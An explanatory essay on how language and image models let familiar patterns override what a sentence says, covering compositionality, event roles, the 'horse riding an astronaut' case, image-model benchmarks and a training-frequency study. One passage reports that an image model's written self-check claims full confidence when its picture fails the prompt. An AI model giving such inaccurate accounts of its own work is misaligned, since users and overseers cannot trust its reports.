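# When a Familiar Pattern Overrides What a Sentence Says: Compositional Failures in Language Models

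## Compositional meaning, event roles and statistical priors

Language models are programs that learn to predict how a text continues by training on very large collections of text. Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Both handle most ordinary requests well, but they can go wrong when a request resembles something familiar and means something else. In 2022, for example, an image generator asked for "a horse riding an astronaut" drew an astronaut riding a horse, swapping the roles of rider and mount. The concepts that describe this kind of error come mostly from linguistics and philosophy and predate these systems.

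### Compositionality

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same five words but describe different events. English speakers understand the second sentence at once, even if they have never heard of a man biting a dog. The usual explanation is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a sentence is determined by the meanings of its words and the way they are put together. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004, last revised November 2025) has the same core. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* adds that meaning depends *only* on these two things, and so not directly on the earlier conversation or the speaker's beliefs. The literal reading of a sentence, the meaning given by its words and grammar, therefore stays the same however unlikely the event is.

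The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the process with "the kitten sleeps quietly". We work out the meanings of "the kitten" and "sleeps quietly", then combine them. For "the man bit the dog", we first combine "bit" with "the dog" to get the property of having bitten the dog, then apply that property to the man. In logical notation, the result is bite(man, dog), where the biter comes first. "The dog bit the man" combines the same words differently and gives bite(dog, man).

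Compositionality has exceptions. "The man kicked the bucket" can mean that he died, which nobody could work out from the meanings of "kicked" and "bucket". Researchers still debate how compositional natural languages are in general, but plain sentences about who bit whom are not the difficult cases.

### Agents and patients

Both biting sentences have an agent, which performs the action, and a patient, which undergoes it. These roles have no sharp boundaries. Levin (2019), in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*, describes the linguist David Dowty's influential 1991 proposal that each role is a cluster of properties. A typical agent takes part deliberately, is sentient, causes a change in another participant and moves relative to it. An assassin has all of these properties, while somebody who merely sees a thing has only some. A typical patient changes state, is affected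 by the other participant's action and stays still.

In Dowty's account, these properties follow from the verb alone and hold in all its uses. The subject of "bit" in an active sentence is always the one that did the biting. The role therefore depends on position in the sentence rather than on the kind of creature, so the man in "the man bit the dog" is as much an agent as the dog in "the dog bit the man".

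English marks event roles in several ways. In an active sentence, the agent comes before the verb and the patient after it. In a passive sentence, the patient comes first and "by" introduces the agent, as in "the man was bitten by the dog". Other prepositions mark other roles. In "Tom broke the window with a rock", an example from Hockenmaier's lecture slides on language processing, "with" introduces the instrument. The slides also include a passive in which the window "was broken by a rock", so "by" does not always introduce someone who acted on purpose. With verbs that take three participants, such as "throw", the participant most like a patient usually becomes the direct object and the remaining one takes a preposition, as in "the man threw the stick to the dog".

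The same event can also be described with different verbs or with a noun. For example, one company sells shares, another buys them, and a reporter mentions the purchase. Jurafsky and Martin (2015), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the underlying task as answering the question "Who did what to whom", whatever the surface form. Readers can do a good part of this from grammar, without world knowledge. *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006), a psychological study, includes the nonsense sentence *The rom mecked the zarg*. Readers can tell that the rom did something to the zarg without knowing any of the three content words.

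### Systematicity

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, gave a name to the regularity that ties such sentences together. Linguistic abilities, they wrote, are systematic: the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others. Whoever understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". (Their own pair was "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John"; the version with Mary is common in later work, for instance in Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2024), in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, whose first author is James Fodor and not the Jerry Fodor of 1988.)

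Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone who memorises a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers do not have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by proposing that sentences have parts, and that "loves" accepts any noun phrase on either side.

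They were criticizing connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with networks of simple connected units, from which today's language models descend. They objected that such a network learns associations whose strength depends on how often things have occurred together, not on how a sentence is built. They also examined a possible repair, in which the network stores each participant with its role attached: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient. This works for one event, but "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" becomes John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient, and the same list fits "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". The list shows that Mary is a patient, but not whether she is loved or hated. To understand sentences, a system has to tie each role to a particular event.

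It is unsettled whether the argument applies to current models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats large language models as a possible counterexample, because if they handle recombined sentences without composing meanings, systematic behaviour does not require composition. Potts (2019), in *Compositionality or generalization?*, cites a related argument from the philosopher Zoltán Szabó, who held that people could understand chess notation systematically even if the notation were not compositional. The pattern also has unclear cases. It is not obvious that everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". So it seems safest to use "systematicity" only for the pattern of abilities, without assuming what causes it.

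### Next-token prediction and three kinds of prior

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, splits "nobler" into "nob" and "ler". Given the beginning of a text, the model computes a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by dividing e^(*s*ᵢ) for each token *i* by the sum of e^(*s*) over all tokens. *Semantics and Deep Learning* (Abzianidze, Bylinina and Paperno, 2024) uses the example "The cat is sitting". A full stop has a score of 7.5 and a probability of 0.34, "on" has 7.1 and 0.23, "under" has 6.0 and 0.08, and "my" has a probability near zero. In training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have scored higher. It does this for far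 more sentences than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime, and the probabilities move towards the proportions in the training text. If people write "man" after "the dog bit the" a hundred times as often as "senator", the model that predicts best will favour "man" by about a hundred to one.

A model's priors come from this training. They are what it expects before it takes the particular words into account. A model needs priors to predict text well, but it also needs grammar, because a model that ignores who bit whom will guess badly at the next sentence of the story. Abzianidze and colleagues note that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, can in principle learn sentence structure and the compositional meaning that goes with it. Neither is built into the design, so the model has to learn both from the same training that teaches it which events, words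 and answers are common.

An event prior reflects how common a whole event is or, for a system that learns from text, how often people write about it. Dogs biting men is one example. A clearer example is Wellington defeating Napoleon at Waterloo, which the sentence "Napoleon defeated Wellington at Waterloo" reverses. Both generals won most of their battles, so neither name on its own suggests a loser, but people often write about Wellington's victory.

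A role prior attaches to a single word and reflects the role it usually plays. In "the hamster arrested the policeman", no familiar event competes with the sentence, because policemen do not arrest hamsters either. But when "policeman" appears near "arrest", the policeman is nearly always the one making the arrest, which favours the wrong answer. In the biting sentences, the event prior and the role prior favour the same answer, so an error could come from either or both.

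An answer prior reflects which answer usually follows a familiar question and does not involve agents or patients. For example, people who ask whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of steel weighs more expect to hear that the two weigh the same. If the question specifies two kilograms of feathers instead, the feathers weigh more, but nearly all the wording that normally leads up to "the same" remains.

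### Overrides and other errors

An override is an error in which a system answers as if it had received the familiar reading, against the words. A simple calculation shows how a prior can win. Let the ratio of the two readings after the sentence arrives equal their ratio beforehand multiplied by how much better one of them accounts for the words:

P(familiar | words) / P(literal | words) = [P(familiar) / P(literal)] × [P(words | familiar) / P(words | literal)]

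Suppose, with invented figures, that dogs bite men a thousand times as often as men bite dogs, and that a writer who means the ordinary event writes "the man bit the dog" by mistake once in ten thousand times. If a writer who means the unusual event nearly always words it that way, the literal reading is about ten times as likely as the familiar one. If dogs bit men a hundred thousand times as often, the familiar reading would be about ten times as likely as the literal one. Language models do not necessarily do this calculation, but it shows that an override can be a reasonable inference, since the writer sometimes did make a mistake. The answer still counts as an override, because the definition compares it with the words and not with what the writer probably meant. The definition also leaves open how the error came about. The system may never have worked out the literal reading, or it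 may have worked it out and then chosen the familiar one.

Lack of knowledge is one of several other problems that can look like an override. A reader who doesn't know the word "lugubrious" needs an explanation of it, and knowing grammar won't help. We can check for this problem by putting the same words in their usual arrangement. If a system that fails to draw a horse riding an astronaut also fails to draw an astronaut riding a horse, it has a gap in its knowledge, and the first failure is not evidence of an override.

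When a sentence is ambiguous, it is appropriate to use a prior to choose the likelier reading. For example, "Mary saw a man with binoculars" can literally mean either that Mary looked through the binoculars or that the man carried them. A prior can override what a sentence says only when the grammar allows just one reading, as in "the man bit the dog".

Some sentences are too complex for most people to follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss the example "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", in which the girl hit the boy, the boy kissed the man and the man moved. They attributed the difficulty to limits on memory and attention, and pointed out that people easily follow a longer chain about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. A five-word sentence with one verb does not strain memory or attention in this way, so a mistake about it needs another explanation.

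Finally, some new combinations have no familiar version to compete with. Examples include "The rom mecked the zarg" and the items in controlled tests such as SCAN, which uses simple commands in unfamiliar combinations to measure compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of known parts. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", the textbook example of systematicity, also belong here because neither is the standard version. The pair therefore tests whether a system tracks structure when no familiar reading competes with it. Errors on such items can go in any direction, whereas an override always goes towards the familiar reading.

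### Why reversed sentences are the better test

A system can correctly answer that the dog did the biting in "the dog bit the man" without composing the sentence's meaning. Someone given only the words "bit", "dog" and "man", in no order, would give the same answer. Some older methods of representing sentences also discard word order. They assign each word a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word, and add the vectors. Since dog + bit + man = man + bit + dog, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same representation. Fodor and colleagues point out that two more complex methods, element-wise multiplication and circular convolution, discard word order too. A system that relies on any of these methods must give the same answer for both sentences, and word association will lead it to name the dog as the biter.

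Reversed sentences, in which the usual agent and patient swap places, separate association from composition. Other implausible sentences, meaning grammatical sentences about events that rarely or never happen, can do this too, but a reversed sentence uses the same words as the ordinary version, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain a difference in the answers. A model could still answer correctly by always naming the first noun as the agent. Passive sentences reveal this shortcut because they put the patient first.

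| Sentence | Biter, by the grammar | Answer from word association | Answer from "first noun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | dog | dog | dog |
| The man bit the dog | man | dog | man |
| The man was bitten by the dog | dog | dog | man |
| The dog was bitten by the man | man | dog | dog |

Each shortcut gets two of the four sentences right, and both get the last one wrong. Either would be right much more often in everyday text, where most sentences are active and describe ordinary events.

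Some sentences that reverse the usual roles are too familiar to be good tests of whether a model uses grammar. "Man bites dog" is an old newsroom phrase for a story worth printing, and it will have appeared many times in the training data of a model trained on journalism. The model may interpret it correctly more because the phrase is familiar than because of the grammar. A less familiar reversal, such as "the patient vaccinated the nurse", would be a stricter test.

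## The horse riding an astronaut

OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and a picture of an astronaut riding a horse became famous as its mascot. At the time, hardly anybody had ever written the reverse, "a horse riding an astronaut". In May, Google announced a competitor, Imagen, and claimed in its publicity that the model had a "deep level of language understanding".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, disputed the claim on 28 May in an essay, *Horse rides astronaut*. He granted that Imagen drew an astronaut riding a horse at least as well as DALL-E 2 did. He then showed four attempts at "a horse riding an astronaut" by Imagen and four by another model, all of them wrong. Google had not let him try Imagen, so he relied on examples from the Imagen paper and others that people had posted online.

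Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, had already posted two rewordings on 25 May, as bneyshabur, that made a correct picture more likely: "A horse riding on back of an astronaut" and "A horse riding on shoulders of an astronaut". With "shoulders", almost every picture was correct. He thought this was because "shoulders" gives the model more hints, whereas people often use "on back of" to describe riding a horse. He admitted that needing a rewording was not ideal.

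### From sentence to picture

Systems like Imagen have two main parts. A text encoder turns the sentence into vectors, and an image generator turns those vectors and some random noise into a picture.

The generator is a diffusion model. In training, a program adds noise to a picture, and a network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. Many systems make two estimates per step, one with the sentence and one without, and exaggerate the difference between them. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the formula:

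ε̃ = (1 + *w*) · ε(*z*, *p*, *t*) − *w* · ε(*z*, ∅, *t*)

Here *z* is the noisy picture, *t* the step, *p* the encoded sentence and ∅ an empty prompt. A higher *w* makes the picture follow the text more closely, but it can only amplify a difference the network has learned. If the network's estimates for "a horse riding an astronaut" and "an astronaut riding a horse" are nearly the same, raising *w* only pushes the picture further toward an astronaut on a horse.

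DALL-E 2 and Imagen differ more in their encoders than in their generators. DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, which *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022) describes as a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Training pushes a picture and its caption towards similar vectors. A list of the things in the caption is usually enough to pick out the right picture, so this training does little to teach CLIP who is riding whom. Imagen's encoder, according to Google's paper, was T5-XXL, a language model that Google had already trained on text alone to fill in missing stretches. The engineers froze it, keeping its internal numbers fixed while they trained the generator.

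So Imagen's failure does involve a language model, but only indirectly. T5 only encoded the prompt as vectors, and the generator had to work out from them who was riding whom. This could have failed in at least three ways, each of which would produce an astronaut on a horse. T5's vectors may not have encoded the roles. They may have encoded them in a form that the generator never learned to use, since captions seldom require it. Or the generator may have used the roles, but too weakly to outweigh what it had learned about horses and riders.

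Later work suggests that the weak point varies between systems. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) compares Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder, with Sana, whose encoder is the language model Gemma. Rewriting the text to say where things should go tended to help Sana more, and guiding the link between words and image regions tended to help Stable Diffusion more. The paper suggests this is probably because CLIP represents relations poorly and Gemma represents them readily. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines the next stage and finds that, in the models it studies, a few specialised components carry relation words from the text to the picture. These components become active at the first step, before any image information exists. A relation could be lost at this stage even if the encoder had recorded it correctly.

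### Marcus's argument

Marcus concluded that Imagen's failure could have only one explanation. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Imagen can draw a horse riding an astronaut, because it did so for Neyshabur.
2. Given the plain sentence "a horse riding an astronaut", it does not.
3. A system that can draw a scene from one wording, but not from another that is just as sensible, does not understand the second wording.
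4. So Imagen does not understand "a horse riding an astronaut".

He added that this casts doubt on the successes as well. If Imagen can't combine "horse", "riding" and "astronaut" according to the prompt's grammar, it may have drawn the astronaut riding the horse by something closer to keyword matching.

Neyshabur's pictures seem to show that Imagen can draw a horse riding an astronaut, and Marcus used them against the people who had defended the system on Twitter. By his account, the AI researcher Joscha Bach suggested, partly as a joke, that Imagen had the wrong training set. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, proposed that Imagen had rejected the request because it had acquired some common sense. Gaspar Begus, a professor at Berkeley, wondered whether it had learned how often different arrangements of things occur in the world. Marcus answered that all three were wrong because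 Imagen could draw the scene.

That answer works against anyone who thinks Imagen could not draw the scene or never did, but not against Begus. A prior makes some pictures less likely without ruling them out, so a different wording can change the result while the prior stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that the generator favours the astronaut on horseback by a thousand to one, and that the plain sentence, correctly encoded, favours the literal reading by a hundred to one. The familiar picture still wins by ten to one. If "shoulders" adds another factor of a hundred, the literal picture wins by ten to one and almost every image comes out right. Marcus and Neyshabur saw this pattern, and in this example it occurs even though the encoder represents both wordings correctly.

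The same figures show that four pictures can establish little about premise 2, because a system that draws the literal scene once in eleven attempts will still fail four times in a row about two thirds of the time. Marcus acknowledged that his analysis was not a proper experiment and might be wrong, and he compared it to found art.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. If "understand" applies to the whole system, the premise is reasonable, because someone who types a plain request and gets the opposite can't rely on the system to follow plain requests. Photographs of horses riding astronauts may be extremely rare, but that is a poor excuse for the error, because a person who types those words almost certainly wants that picture, and a system with common sense about requests would take this into account. If "understand" applies only to the encoder, the conclusion doesn't follow. Marcus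 himself placed the problem in the connection between language and images, and that connection can fail even when the encoder represents the roles correctly.

Marcus gave three reasons for thinking he was right despite having no access to Imagen. The first was that Google's paper contained another failure of the same type, which slightly enlarges a small sample. The second was that when a laboratory at Berkeley asked for a stack of coloured blocks, Imagen left out the grey cube and put the red cone on a blue cube instead of a blue cylinder. There was no familiar stack of blocks that could have replaced the one requested, so this was not an override. I think this is better evidence than the horse that Imagen had trouble with structure in general, although a prompt with four objects is also harder. The third was that nothing in the design of Imagen or DALL-E 2 derives a syntactic tree from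 the sentence. This is less convincing for Imagen, because a language model can learn sentence structure from text without a separate step for it.

### What "shoulders" adds

The grammar of "a horse riding an astronaut" unambiguously makes the horse the rider. To a competent reader, "on shoulders of" adds only where on the astronaut the horse is sitting.

Neyshabur's best rewording is weak evidence that Imagen could read the sentence, because the word "shoulders" could help even a system that ignores grammar. People carry children on their shoulders, and hardly anyone talks about riding on a horse's shoulders. Given just the words "horse", "riding", "shoulders" and "astronaut", in any order, association alone would suggest that the astronaut is carrying the horse. Asking Imagen for "an astronaut riding on shoulders of a horse" would be a useful test. If that also produced a horse on top of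 an astronaut, it would suggest that the word "shoulders" was determining who rides whom, regardless of word order.

"On back of" is more interesting because it improved the pictures, even though, as Neyshabur noted, the phrase usually goes with riding a horse. For a system that only matches keywords, it should have made them worse. Perhaps Imagen could interpret the short phrase "back of an astronaut" even when it failed on the whole sentence. But Neyshabur gave no counts, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is.

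### Tests of DALL-E 2

In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus and Davis (2022) noticed that a feature named in a caption generally appeared somewhere in the picture, though not always on the right object. The Harvard psychologists Conwell and Ullman then ran a larger experiment with 15 relations. Eight were physical, such as "in" and "under", and seven involved an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". For each relation, they drew five pairs at random from six objects and six agents, with a few restrictions (for instance, only a box or a bowl could contain something). They collected 18 pictures for each of the 75 resulting prompts, or 1,350 in total. The 169 participants in the final sample each looked at ten grids of pictures and picked out every picture that matched the sentence above the grid.

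On average, participants judged that 22.2% of the pictures matched their prompts. The average was 28.4% for relations with an agent and 16.9% for physical ones, and no relation scored reliably above 50%. Scores also varied a lot within a relation. "Child touching a bowl" scored 87%, while "a monkey touching an iguana" scored 11%. Conwell and Ullman suspected that the higher score came from training pictures of children with bowls. To make the same point, they gave an example from outside the main test, in which DALL-E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon.

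The cup on a spoon looks like a case where a familiar pattern overrode the prompt. Most of the 75 prompts instead measure compositional generalisation, which DALL-E 2 was poor at. They don't test for an override, because random pairs such as a monkey and an iguana usually have no familiar arrangement.

In *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes*, Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested DALL-E 2 on eight grammatical phenomena and found poor performance on all of them. They used the first set of pictures for each prompt, then repeated every test. For "the dog is chasing the man" and "the man is chasing the dog", every picture contained a man and a dog, but it was unclear who was chasing whom, or in some cases whether anyone was being chased. "The woman broke the vase" produced fairly accurate pictures, but the passive version mostly produced a vase, often without a woman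 or any sign of breaking.

DALL-E 2 muddled even the familiar sentence in the chasing pictures, which suggests that it had no reliable way to show who does what to whom, rather than that a familiar pattern overrode the wording. The linguist Hadas Kotek (2023) saw something similar in informal tests, mostly on Stable Diffusion XL. When she changed "the woman saw the man with the binoculars" to "the man saw the woman with the binoculars", the woman still held the binoculars.

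DALL-E 2 may also have been unusually prone to this kind of error because it depended on CLIP. CLIP was one of the models tested in the original study of Winoground, a benchmark in which a model has to match two pictures with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, reports that none of those models did much better than chance, while people scored about 90%.

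### Reversed relations in later models

In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Conwell and Ullman's prompts to DALL-E 3, after changing 25 to avoid its content filters. In OpenAI's product, GPT-4 sometimes rewrites a prompt before it reaches DALL-E 3, so the researchers made sure each prompt arrived unchanged. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation the researchers compared. For "in", "on" and "near", average agreement rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8.

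Next, Fu and colleagues swapped the two participants in 30 prompts, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Agreement fell significantly, most for "on", "in" and "chasing". It hardly changed for "near" and "touching", as we would expect, since swapping the participants there doesn't change the meaning. The researchers also found that sentences to which the language model GPT-3 assigned lower probability led to worse pictures, but the correlation was only 0.09, so sentence probability explains almost none of the variation.

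Malakouti and Kovashka built a test, RoleBench, entirely out of such pairs. It covers ten actions, including chasing, riding, feeding and carrying, each in a familiar version and a reversed one. One of the reversed prompts is a horse riding an astronaut. A separate model, VQAScore, rated how well each picture matched its own prompt and how well it matched the opposite one.

| Image model | Familiar request: fit with request | Familiar request: fit with opposite | Reversed request: fit with request | Reversed request: fit with opposite |
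|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 84.0 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 79.7 |
| SD3 | 82.6 | 53.3 | 56.4 | 73.6 |
| SD3.5 | 84.9 | 51.3 | 59.5 | 80.4 |
| AuraFlow2 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 74.6 | 84.7 |
| DALL-E 3 | 88.3 | 60.6 | 68.9 | 84.9 |

When given the reversed requests, all five models produced pictures that fitted the familiar sentence better than the requested one. But VQAScore may itself favour familiar sentences, and a scorer that rated "a cat chasing a mouse" higher whatever the picture showed would produce much the same table. The scores do depend partly on the pictures, since the gap for SDXL shrank from 23.1 points to 7.9 after Malakouti and Kovashka gave the model extra training, and human judges also preferred the new pictures. I still trust the direction of these results more than their size.

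Malakouti and Kovashka based the extra training on a comparison. The models failed at "mouse chasing cat" but managed "mouse chasing boy", which must also be rare in photographs. However, a cat chasing a mouse is a common scene, unlike a boy chasing a mouse. So they trained SDXL on scenes such as a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat, and it got better at drawing a mouse chasing a cat. This is better evidence of an override than anything from 2022, because the models could draw a mouse as the chaser but failed when the prompt reversed a familiar scene. An earlier study of Stable Diffusion 2.1, *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023), supports the same conclusion with counts from the training data.

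Marcus kept returning to his own example. In *Horse rides Astronaut, redux*, he added a bowl of cherries to the prompt to avoid repeating a widely discussed string, and his single attempt did not produce a horse riding an astronaut. Google's Gemini eventually drew the scene in one picture out of three, after several rounds of re-prompting. In *Image generation*, he reports that Imagen 4 failed at the same scene four times out of four when he tried it in June 2025.

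### Scott Alexander's bet

The blogger Scott Alexander expected problems like these to disappear as models improved. One of his readers, Vitor, thought solving them properly might be as hard as building general AI, and in June 2022 they bet $100 on it. Under the terms Alexander gives in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the best image model available on 1 June 2025 would get ten attempts at each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one attempt was right in every detail. The prompts included a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat, and an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick.

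None of these is a reversed sentence, but some have a more familiar alternative. In 2022, for example, image models tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

Alexander claimed victory after three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, on the strength of pictures from Imagen. Evaluators at the data-labelling company Surge AI disagreed, and he withdrew the claim. The results over the three years were:

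| Date | Model | Prompts right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

The judges didn't always agree. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gives the model a score of four out of five. The writer Gwern, whom both sides had accepted as referee, confirmed that Alexander had won in 2025.

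Marcus had objected to the first claim of victory on statistical grounds: there were only five prompts, Alexander had tried five models and reported the best, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. That last rule made the test much easier to pass, since a model that gets a scene right one time in five will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. Alexander replied that he had claimed only "some evidence". By 2025 the objection was much weaker, because GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try.

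In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years and could have ended up in training data. He also found new failures within an hour, and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. GPT-4o failed four times in a row on one of his prompts, which asked for five characters on a stage, including someone with only one arm, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels.

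I think Marcus is right that five public prompts can't establish mastery, and Alexander himself reported that GPT-4o still failed a longer prompt. But the errors Marcus described in his first stage picture were an extra arm, a missing head and an unwanted wheel. He did not mention the child carrying the donkey, the item most like a reversed sentence. A long list of odd body parts mainly tests whether a model can keep track of many details. Even on odd body parts, *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) found ChatGPT "very substantially improved" in July 2025 compared with November 2024.

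### Image models in 2025 and 2026

Recent image models handle ordinary relations well. On *UniGenBench++* (2025), Google's Nano Banana Pro scores about 89 to 97 out of 100 in the action and relationship categories.

Many systems still do worse on requests that go against expectations. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tests them with counterfactual scenes from several sciences. Most open-weight models' scores dropped sharply on these scenes, and the models that were best at ordinary scenes didn't always hold up better. The leading closed models, such as Nano Banana Pro, did much better. But on the deliberately difficult prompts of *GenOlympiad* (2026), some of which are counterfactual, Nano Banana Pro's strict score was only 23.9, the best among the closed image models.

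Some of the remaining difficulty is in turning the request into a description the image model can use, much as it was when Neyshabur reworded his prompt. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the GenOlympiad prompts, the strict score of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 rose from 14.9 to 33.0, with no change to the image model. But the gain was very limited for spatial and 3D reasoning, and rewriting with a smaller model hardly helped. Checking the finished picture is less dependable than rewriting the prompt. Nano Banana Pro produces a written reasoning trace with each image, which ends by comparing the result with the prompt. *Banana100* (2026) found that this check tended to report full confidence even when the picture completely failed to match the prompt.

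None of these benchmarks isolates reversed agents and patients, but one anecdote is encouraging. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. However, the prompt included the hint that they all balance on top of each other, and a horse riding an astronaut had by then been a well-known test for four years. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of reversed relations on the image models of 2026, so it is unclear how often they would still fail with less famous examples, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger.

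## How training frequency predicts which requests fail

Gaspar Begus suggested that Imagen had learned how often different scenes occur. Testing an idea like this requires searching a model's training data. Researchers can do this with Stable Diffusion 2.1 because its training pictures and captions come from a public collection called LAION. In *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023), Charles Lovering and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University counted how often the captions described particular scenes and compared the counts with how well the model drew them.

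### Counting relations in the captions

Lovering and Pavlick ran a parser, a program that identifies grammatical relations, on about 1.37 billion captions. It found a subject, a verb and an object in about a tenth of them. Many captions, such as "Suki Round Coffee Table", have no such structure. The parser extracted about 50 million different triads, such as ⟨dog, chase, ball⟩. From these and from combinations that never appeared, Lovering and Pavlick chose about 769 triads made of common words, leaving out any that nobody could draw, such as "I love it".

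The model generated one picture per triad, from a prompt like "A photograph of a dog chasing a ball". In every prompt, the subject was the agent and the object was the patient. Five people rated how well each picture matched its prompt on a five-point scale, which Lovering and Pavlick rescaled to 0–1.

Finally, they fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the rating from a weighted sum of counts:

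rating ≈ *a* + *b*₁ · log(SVO + 1) + *b*₂ · log(OVS + 1) + terms for the single words

SVO is the number of captions with the requested relation, and OVS is the number with the reverse. For the request "a ball chasing a dog", SVO counts captions with balls chasing dogs, and OVS counts those with dogs chasing balls. The remaining terms count the same words in other triads. The two that matter most here are xxS, which is how often the requested agent (the ball) appears elsewhere as an object, and Oxx, which is how often the requested patient (the dog) appears elsewhere as a subject. The logarithms are base 10, so each weight *b* is the predicted change in the rating when one count grows about tenfold and the others stay the same.

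For relations whose reverse never appeared in the captions, the weight on SVO was +0.31. If one triad appeared 9 times and another appeared 999 times, adding one to each count gives 10 and 1,000, whose base-10 logarithms are 1 and 3. The logarithms differ by 2, so the formula predicts a rating 2 × 0.31 = 0.62 higher for the more common triad.

This is only a rough guide, because a straight line has no upper limit and the ratings stop at 1. Going from no appearances to 9,999 would raise the predicted rating by 1.24, more than the whole scale. The true curve has to flatten somewhere, and 0.31 is an average slope over the triads in the sample. Individual results also vary a lot. Of the 26 prompts whose triads appeared more than 100 times, 18 had an average rating above 0.75, which Lovering and Pavlick counted as success, but some triads that appeared ten times or fewer also did well. The correlation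 between frequency and rating was 0.42, so frequency alone accounts for about 18% of the variation.

### When the reverse relation is common

The regression can separate two kinds of prior that are mixed together in "the man bit the dog". OVS measures the event prior, which is how familiar the competing scene is. The counts for single words measure role priors, which are the roles the dog and the ball usually play. Lovering and Pavlick ran the regression separately on four groups of requests. In the table, "ns" marks weights that are not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them.

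| | Reverse never seen | Request never seen | Both seen, request commoner | Both seen, request rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested relation (SVO) | +0.31 | – | +0.25 | +0.14 |
| Reverse relation (OVS) | – | −0.06 (ns) | −0.40 | −0.11 (ns) |
| Requested agent as object elsewhere (xxS) | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.18 | +0.04 (ns) |
| Requested patient as subject elsewhere (Oxx) | −0.18 | +0.10 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
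| Average rating | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

If familiar scenes replace their reversals, the reverse count should hurt performance most when the request goes against the training data. Lovering and Pavlick expected this effect but did not find it. For relations that never appeared in training, the weight on the reverse count was −0.06 (p = 0.38), which means that if the true weight were zero, a weight at least this far from zero would occur by chance 38% of the time.

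The reverse count did hurt, by 0.40 per tenfold increase, when the requested order was the more common one. So the more often captions mentioned a ball chasing a dog, the worse the model drew a dog chasing a ball. This is a real effect of competition, but the rarer scene is interfering with the familiar one. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the effects may be weaker for the rarer order because the model draws those scenes badly anyway. The average ratings of 0.50 and 0.46 are too close for this explanation to be convincing on its own.

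However, the results do not rule out the usual story. A weight of −0.06 with a p-value of 0.38 implies a margin of error that runs from about −0.2 to +0.07. At −0.2, a thousandfold difference in the reverse count would still lower the rating by 0.6. The real margin is probably wider, because the regression treats five ratings of the same picture as five independent results. When Lovering and Pavlick averaged the ratings first, the p-value for the +0.14 in the last column rose from 0.04 to 0.23. Another version, which allowed for differences between raters, gave −0.14 for the reverse count in that column, just enough to pass the usual test of significance. (The version with averaged ratings also lists −0.10 instead of −0.40 for the reverse count. This is probably a misprint, since averaging five ratings per picture cannot change the slope, and the version that allowed for raters gave −0.41.)

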